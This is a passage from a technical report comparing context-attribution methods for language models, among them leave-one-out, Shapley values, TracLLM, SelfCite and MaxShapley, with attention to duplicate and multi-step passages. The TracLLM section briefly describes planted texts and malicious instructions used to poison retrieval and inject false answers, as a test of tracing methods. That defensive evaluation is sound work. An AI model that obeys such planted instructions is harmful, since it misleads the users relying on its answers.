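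Based on these counts, a yes-or-no test that labels a claim as memory whenever the model can state the value unaided would have an AUROC of about 0.67. That is higher than leave-one-out or removing the whole context achieved on this model. The test cannot distinguish among the 220 known claims because it labels them all as memory. Within that group, the token-level contrast reached only 0.651.

As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, the labels partly measure a model's resistance to contradicting evidence, as well as the source of its original answer. When they moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 4.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. A model might take a date from the original passage and fall back on memory only when the edited date is absurd.

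### When a low score is correct

Cohen-Wang and colleagues would not count all of these low scores as mistakes. They argue that if a model states something it learned in training, context attribution should not attribute the statement to any passage. They warn users that a supporting passage can therefore get a low score when the model already knows the information and does not rely on the context.

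This is a good defence if the question is whether the answer would change without the passage. In the example above, deleting the passage lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.80, so a small score is correct. Trinh and colleagues hold that a faithful method should rank segments the same way after the model has learned the facts, because they still contain knowledge that supports the answer. But a ranking that ignored the model's new knowledge could no longer predict the effect of deleting a segment.

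The defence is weaker if the question is which source the model used. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that knows the information and does not rely on the context. But the score would be just as low for a model that knows the information and still takes it from the passage, because that model can recall it from memory once the passage is removed.

Philosophers call a similar problem preemption. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone breaks it just before the second arrives. The first throw broke the bottle, even though it would have broken anyway. David Lewis's 1973 theory explained causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, and doubts about such cases led him to revise it substantially, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies the point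 to neural networks and argues that ablations systematically miss causes when more than one is sufficient.

Removing a passage can therefore show that an answer depended on it, but when the model's memory is also sufficient, removal cannot show that the model did not use the passage. Replacing a value does not settle this either, because it shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, and in ordinary use they often agree. In the 191 cases where Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages, it plausibly read the original ones too, but it could have recalled the original value from memory and changed its answer only because the edited text contradicted it.

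### Looking for the source inside the model

The remaining option is to examine the original run. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. To build the training examples, they checked whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage. If it could, they removed the name so that the model had to answer from memory; otherwise, they left it in so that the model had to read it.

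On new examples of this kind, the probes distinguished the two sources with an F1 score of up to 0.96 (averaged over the two classes, where 1 is perfect). Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain only part of the probes' success. When the researchers paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, a probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it was not simply detecting that the prompt contained a passage.

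When either the passage or the model's memory alone was enough to produce the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. If this is right, models usually take an answer from the passage even when they could have produced it from memory, and in such cases they used many of the passages even though removing them had almost no measured effect.

However, these cases had no independent check of the source, and the probe's training examples never had both sources available at once. The probe also did worse, scoring 0.724, when an unrelated passage contained the exact words of the answer. This suggests it responds partly to matching text, which is always present when a passage states the answer, so 87.1% may be too high.

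Accurate prediction also does not establish that a model uses the information the probe detects. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that a representation may predict which source a model follows, and changing it may even alter the answer, even if its natural variation plays no part in the choice. Blocking the passage's influence inside the model would have the same problem as deleting the text, because recall could take over just as backup heads do. An investigator would also have to hold the model's recall at its level in the original run, which requires knowing where in the model recall happens.

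## What follows for attribution methods

When contributions do not add up, no single score can be used to answer every question about a passage, so users have to decide what they want to know before choosing a method. The table lists five common questions, the quantity to compute for each, and the number of model runs needed to compute it for a prompt with ten passages.

| Question | Quantity to measure | Model runs |
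|---|---|---|
| What happens if this passage goes? | Leave-one-out score | 2, or 11 to score all ten passages |
| Can this set of passages go safely? | Joint removal effect of the set | 2 |
| Is this set enough for the answer? | Value of the set alone, compared with the full prompt | 2 |
| How should the passages share the credit? | Shapley value | 1,024 |
| Which passages depend on each other? | Interaction of each pair in the full prompt | 56 |

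### Removing one passage

A leave-one-out score is exactly the effect of removing one passage, so its main drawback for this question is the amount of computation it needs for long prompts. AttriBoT, the approximation by Liu and colleagues, reduces this computation in several ways. Since each token attends only to earlier text, AttriBoT can reuse the calculations for everything before a removed passage, which made scoring about 1.6 times faster. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to measure the probability of the large model's answer. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion version, and the correlation for a 1-billion model was 0.88.

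AttriBoT's hierarchical search first scores whole paragraphs by removing each one in turn. It then scores the sentences of the best paragraphs in a shortened prompt that contains only those paragraphs. Suppose a prompt has ten paragraphs of five sentences each. Exact scores take 50 removals that each leave 49 sentences, so the model processes 2,450 sentences in total. A search that keeps two paragraphs makes ten removals that each leave 45 sentences and ten that each leave nine, for a total of 540 sentences, less than a quarter as many.

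To test the accuracy of the approximate methods, Liu and colleagues computed exact leave-one-out scores, used a statistical test to find the sentences with unusually high scores, and checked how near the top the methods ranked them. On HotpotQA, where a context averages 41 sentences, the 8-billion model's top ten included 85% of these high-scoring sentences. Keeping fewer paragraphs made the hierarchical search faster but less accurate. With its shortcuts combined, AttriBoT could run over 300 times faster than exact scoring, and it matched ContextCite's agreement with the exact scores using a small fraction of the compute. The researchers also compared the rankings with the sentences that human annotators had marked as important, and found that a 300-fold speed-up lowered average precision by only about 10%.

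Comparing a method's scores with exact scores does not penalise the method for missing duplicates, because the exact scores miss them too. The comparison can even penalise ContextCite for correctly giving both copies a positive score.

The first round of the hierarchical search can discard both copies of a fact that appears in two paragraphs. Suppose the third and eighth paragraphs both state the fact behind the answer, as in the report's first example. Removing either one alone lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.1. If two paragraphs of background score 0.3 and 0.4, the search keeps those and discards both copies. It then scores sentences in a prompt where the answer's log-probability is about −5.0 instead of −0.2. The second round has to measure this value anyway, so comparing it with the full prompt's value would reveal the mistake without extra computation.

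If both copies are in the same paragraph, that paragraph scores 4.8 and the search keeps it, but each copy scores only 0.1 in the second round. If the copies are in different paragraphs and the search keeps only one of those paragraphs, the remaining copy scores about 4.7. That is far from its exact leave-one-out score of 0.1, but it points the user to the fact.

Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the input before computing leave-one-out scores. This works well for copied text. It is harder when independently written documents state the same fact, because they may share few words. Ross and colleagues tested documents of this kind from different genres.

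### Choosing passages to delete

Suppose someone shortens a ten-passage prompt by deleting every passage with a leave-one-out score below 0.5. Passages 1 and 2 are the duplicates from the first example, passage 3 separately adds 3.0 to the log-probability, and the other seven have no effect. The duplicates score 0.1 each, so the rule deletes both along with the seven irrelevant passages.

| | Log-probability | Probability |
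|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Predicted after the deletion, by adding the scores | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Measured after the deletion | −5.0 | 0.007 |
| Measured after deleting one passage at a time | −0.3 | 0.74 |

The last row comes from a safer procedure, which deletes the passage with the lowest score and then rescores the rest. Once one duplicate is deleted, the other scores 4.7, so it stays. For ten passages this takes at most 1 + 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 56 runs. The user should compare each new value with that of the full prompt, not that of the previous step, to keep many small losses from adding up.

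This procedure measures the effect of every deletion it makes, but it may not find the shortest safe prompt. For example, passage A may contain everything that B and C provide together. All three then have leave-one-out scores near zero. If the procedure deletes A first, it has to keep both B and C, but if it had deleted B first, it could then have deleted C and kept only A.

Scoring passages by Shapley value reduces the risk but does not remove it. Each duplicate in this example has a Shapley value of 2.4, so the same cutoff would keep both. But if ten copies shared the 4.8 units, each would score 0.48 and the rule would delete them all. With any scoring method, one more run on the shortened prompt shows whether the deletion is safe.

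### Finding the texts behind an answer

Someone investigating a false answer has the opposite aim, which is to find the passages whose removal would change it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, designed a search for this purpose. The user chooses K, the number of texts to return, which is five by default. With 200 texts, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the texts into eight groups of 25.
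2. Score each group and keep the best five.
3. Split each remaining group in half, which gives ten groups of 12 or 13, and score them again.
4. Repeat until each of the best five groups is a single text.

Each round scores at most ten groups, so the search can estimate Shapley values, which would take too much computation for 200 separate texts. AttriBoT instead uses leave-one-out scores, which are near zero for both groups when two groups each contain a copy of a fact. Shapley values divide the credit between the two groups, so the search is likely to keep both.

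TracLLM adds the groups in 20 random orders, records how much each group raises the probability of the answer, and averages only the largest 20% of that group's increases. With enough orders, each of up to five duplicates scores the full value of the fact instead of an equal share, because it comes before the other duplicates in at least 20% of the orders. Each of up to five passages that are useful only together also scores their full value, because it comes after the others equally often. This makes all of these passages easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total, and they still do not show whether the passages are duplicates or steps in a chain.

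TracLLM also runs the search with two other scores: the probability of the answer given one text alone, and the leave-one-out score, which it doubles. A text's final score is the highest of the three. This covers both pure cases, since a duplicate scores well alone and a necessary step scores well on leave-one-out. A high final score means the text matters in at least one kind of context, so it does not predict the effect of removing that text from the full prompt.

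Wang and colleagues tested the methods on attacks, where they knew which texts were responsible. For each question, they added five texts supporting a false answer to a large collection, and the system retrieved 50 texts. Any one of the five could generally produce the false answer, so this also tests redundancy. The table shows the share of planted texts among each method's five top-ranked texts, in tests with Llama-3.1-8B. Random choice would give about 0.10.

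| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 19–33 |
| Each text alone | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 | about 2 |
| Estimated Shapley, 10 orders | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 108–152 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 102–180 |
| TracLLM | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 96–144 |

Leave-one-out finds only about a quarter to a third of the planted texts, which is strong evidence that redundancy makes it fail in realistic prompts. Testing each text alone does almost as well as TracLLM in a small fraction of the time, but it fails when texts work only together. In another test with GPT-4o mini, one planted text gave a false fact from a magazine and another told the model to trust the magazine. Testing each text alone found 36% of these planted texts, while TracLLM found 91%.

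The researchers also prove that the search finds every responsible text in the two pure cases, where the answer requires either all the texts in some set or any one of them. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and a K at least as large as the set. It relies on the fact that a group without any responsible text has a Shapley value of zero, while a group with one has a positive value. The guarantee does not extend to prompts that mix the two relations.

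If an attacker plants more than K texts, the user can remove the ones found, run the model again, and repeat the search if the false answer remains. With ten malicious instructions in a long document, this took 2.11 searches on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. Running the model again directly measures the combined effect of removing the texts, so it does not depend on adding their scores.

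### Choosing ablations with a bandit method

Another way to save runs is to choose the ablations more carefully while still fitting a weighted sum. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. Their method assumes that

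average log-probability per token = w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the passages kept + noise

The method starts with a range of plausible values for each passage's weight. In each round, it draws a random value for each passage from its range, keeps the passages whose values are positive, runs the model, and updates the ranges. Later rounds therefore concentrate on passages that seem useful.

With 40 runs on HotpotQA, removing the three sentences this bandit method ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 0.676. The drop was 0.614 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and 0.591 for ContextCite. On news summaries, the bandit method and SHAP were almost equal, at 0.840 and 0.843. The bandit method therefore finds important sentences efficiently in some kinds of text, but its weights are still additive scores.

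When passages are duplicates, concentrating on useful passages can hide the fact that their contributions do not add up. In the first example, a baseline of −0.4 plus a weight of 0.1 for each copy perfectly fits the three contexts with at least one copy, but it predicts −0.4 instead of the true −5.0 for the context with neither. As the method learns to keep useful passages, it becomes less likely to try that context, so the result depends on whether an early round included it.

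Pan and colleagues argue that their method captures interactions implicitly, through a matrix that records which passages it has tested together. However, the formula for updating this matrix uses only the list of passages in each subset, not the measured log-probability. If the method tested the same subsets for a pair of duplicate passages and for a two-step question, the two matrices would be identical. The measurements do influence which subsets the method tests next, so the matrix may contain some indirect information about interactions. But it does not give their size or sign, and the fitted function is still a plain sum.

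### Testing a set of citations

A citation often includes several sentences, and a reader wants to know whether they are enough to support the answer as a group. For each statement in a response, Chuang and colleagues apply two tests to the whole set E of cited sentences. They remove all of them to see whether they were necessary, and keep only them to see whether they are sufficient:

necessity = v(D) − v(D without E)

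sufficiency = v(E) − v(D)

Their method, SelfCite, adds the two results, and v(D) cancels:

reward = v(E) − v(D without E)

Neither test adds up the scores of individual sentences, so interactions between sentences in the set cause no error. The table shows both tests applied to the report's first two examples.

| | Duplicates: cite one | Duplicates: cite both | Two-step: cite one | Two-step: cite both |
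|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Sufficiency | −0.1 | 0 | −4.3 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

The two tests distinguish the examples when applied separately. One duplicate is nearly sufficient but unnecessary, while one step of a chain is necessary but far from sufficient. The combined reward, however, is zero in both cases. It also strongly favours citing both duplicates, even though a reader could check the answer from either one.

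The reward does not penalize length either, because adding a sentence that does not affect v leaves both tests unchanged. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded any citation longer than 384 tokens unless it was a single sentence. Without this limit, the average citation length rose from 93 to 122 tokens. Length became a larger problem when they trained a model to prefer the citations with the highest rewards, which tended to be slightly longer than the originals. The model's citations grew to an average of 153 tokens, and precision on HotpotQA was only 62.9%. When the researchers added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that length no longer distinguished them from the preferred ones, the average fell to 106 tokens and precision rose to 82.3%.

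Testing for necessity and sufficiency together still worked better than testing for either alone. For each statement, the researchers had a model propose up to ten citations and selected the one with the highest reward. GPT-4o judged whether the selected sentences supported the statement. On HotpotQA, the original citations had an F1 score of 64.1. Selecting by necessity alone raised it to 66.6, by sufficiency alone to 67.0, and by their sum to 68.8. This is evidence that the sentences influencing the model's answer also tend to support it.

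SelfCite compares only the citations a model proposes, and on average fewer than five of the ten proposals were distinct, so a better set may never be tested. The tests also don't show which sentence within a set matters. When a model already knows the answer, almost any set looks sufficient. In the earlier example with prior knowledge, even an empty citation would have a sufficiency score of −0.17.

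### Sharing credit

Some uses require credit to be divided, for example if a search company pays publishers whose pages contributed to an answer. Shapley values suit this purpose because they add up to the total, whereas leave-one-out scores give two duplicates almost nothing, as does a score based only on unique information, such as RISE. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid the usual cost of Shapley values by choosing a value function with a simple structure. One language model call splits the answer into key points. Further calls score how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The value of a set of sources is then

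U(S) = sum over key points j of wⱼ · (highest support for point j from any source in S)

where wⱼ is the weight of the key point. The researchers gave all points equal weight in their tests.

The additivity axiom makes it possible to compute Shapley values for each key point separately and add the results. Suppose three sources support one point with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. All three provide the first 0.2, so each receives a third of it, 0.067. The two stronger sources also provide the next 0.4, so each receives another 0.2. The strongest alone provides the last 0.3. The shares are 0.067, 0.267 and 0.567, which sum to 0.9. Once the support scores are available, the computation requires only sorting and simple arithmetic, with no further model runs. For m sources, the time grows in proportion to m · log m for each key point, while listing all subsets would take 2ᵐ steps.

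The researchers tested MaxShapley on about 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with six sources per question. They compared its top-ranked sources with those that two annotators had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources in both sets by the number in either. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, MaxShapley scored 0.88 with GPT-4.1 nano. It used 5.4% of the tokens needed for a full Shapley calculation, in which the model answered from every subset of sources and a judge graded each answer. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

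Agreement with the full calculation's ranking was weaker. The rank correlation was above 0.5 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and lower on MS MARCO, a less carefully curated set of search questions. Part of the disagreement may come from the full calculation, because its judge could be inconsistent. In one example, the judge gave two answers with the same meaning average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

MaxShapley measures support as judged by a language model, not causal effect. It never reruns the model that wrote the answer with a source removed. If that model could already produce the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany without retrieval, a page containing that fact would get full credit even if it had no influence on the answer. This may be acceptable for rewarding useful sources, but the scores do not explain why the model gave its answer.

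The value function can represent duplicates, because they compete for the same key point, and complementary passages, because they support different ones. It cannot represent synergy. For two sources with support scores a and b for a key point, the interaction is

max(a, b) − a − b = −min(a, b)

which is never positive. In the question about the most popular actor's salary from the constructed test cases, the document that identifies the actor gets credit only if a key point mentions that identification, or if the judge counts the document as support for the salary. The good results on multi-step questions suggest that one of these often happens.

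Duplicates also complicate payment. Sources with equal support for a point share its value equally, so a publisher with four of five identical pages would receive four fifths of the credit. Splitting the value first between independent publishers would prevent this, but the search company would have to identify the copies. Patel and colleagues describe a version that increases the total when several sources confirm a point, but warn that copies could make the increase misleading. With a bonus of 0.5 for a second source, for example, two sources that fully support a point would receive 0.75 each instead of 0.5.

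### Checking every pair

None of these scores describes the relation between two particular passages. For a prompt of ten passages, an investigator can measure that relation directly with 56 runs: 1 on the full prompt, 10 with one passage removed, and 45 with two removed. These give every leave-one-out score and every pair's interaction in the full prompt, while testing all subsets would take 1,024 runs. The sign of an interaction usually shows whether the two passages can replace each other or are useful mainly together.

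The pairwise check can miss a group of three or more duplicates, because removing any two leaves another copy. For example, the mudslinging figure in the document that Yuan and colleagues examined appears twice on each of two pages. If each appearance were a separate passage, the fact would appear not to matter under any single or pairwise removal. If each page were one passage, the pairwise check would find the redundancy. The result depends on how the investigator divides the text.

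One more run, with no passages, helps detect larger groups of duplicates. If the passages together raise the log-probability by 5, but removing any one or two of them lowers it by at most 0.1, some larger set must be redundant. Running the model with each passage alone brings the total to 67 runs and may identify the copies, since each copy raises the log-probability by itself.

Pairs are also not enough to predict larger deletions. The natural formula for removing a set R uses the leave-one-out scores and the interactions measured in the full prompt:

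predicted loss = sum of LOO(i) over passages in R − sum of I(i, j) over pairs in R

This formula is exact for removing one or two passages but can fail for three. Suppose three passages are worth G only when all are present. Each leave-one-out score and each of the three pair interactions is then G, so the formula predicts a loss of 3G − 3G = 0 from removing all three, when the true loss is G. As with single scores, anyone planning a larger deletion should run the model on the shortened prompt.

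The number of runs also grows quickly with prompt length. For the 98 sentences in the Antarctica example, the full check would take 4,852 runs. Grouping them into ten sections reduces this to 56, but hides interactions within each section. SPEX and ProxySPEX can search for interactions among individual sentences, but published tests on contexts of this length used hundreds to tens of thousands of runs.

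### When single scores are good enough

Giving each passage a single score has practical advantages. A ranked list of ten passages is easier to understand than ten scores and 45 pairwise interactions, and a method such as ContextCite needs only a few dozen runs of the model. If the purpose is to suggest a few sentences for a person to check, an imperfect order does little harm as long as one copy of each important fact appears near the top. Scores averaged over many contexts are safer for this purpose than leave-one-out scores, which can put every copy of a repeated fact at the bottom.

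Users who already have leave-one-out scores can check whether contributions are additive by running the model once without any passages. If they are, the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅). The duplicates clearly fail this test, but passing it is weaker evidence because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose one prompt contains both the duplicates and the two-step pair from the first section, and each pair supports a different part of the answer. The scores add up to 0.2 + 8.6 = 8.8, close to the true total of 9.6, although they are badly misleading for both pairs.

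Single scores are hardest to justify when people act on them without further checks, for example by deleting passages, paying publishers, or telling a user that a document had no influence. Deletion is easy to check. Scoring ten passages by removing each in turn takes eleven runs, including one with the full prompt, and a twelfth run without any of the passages chosen for deletion measures their joint effect directly. Payment has no equally simple test, because the right division depends on what the payer wants to reward. If the model can give the same answer without any passages, removing them all cannot show that a document had no influence.
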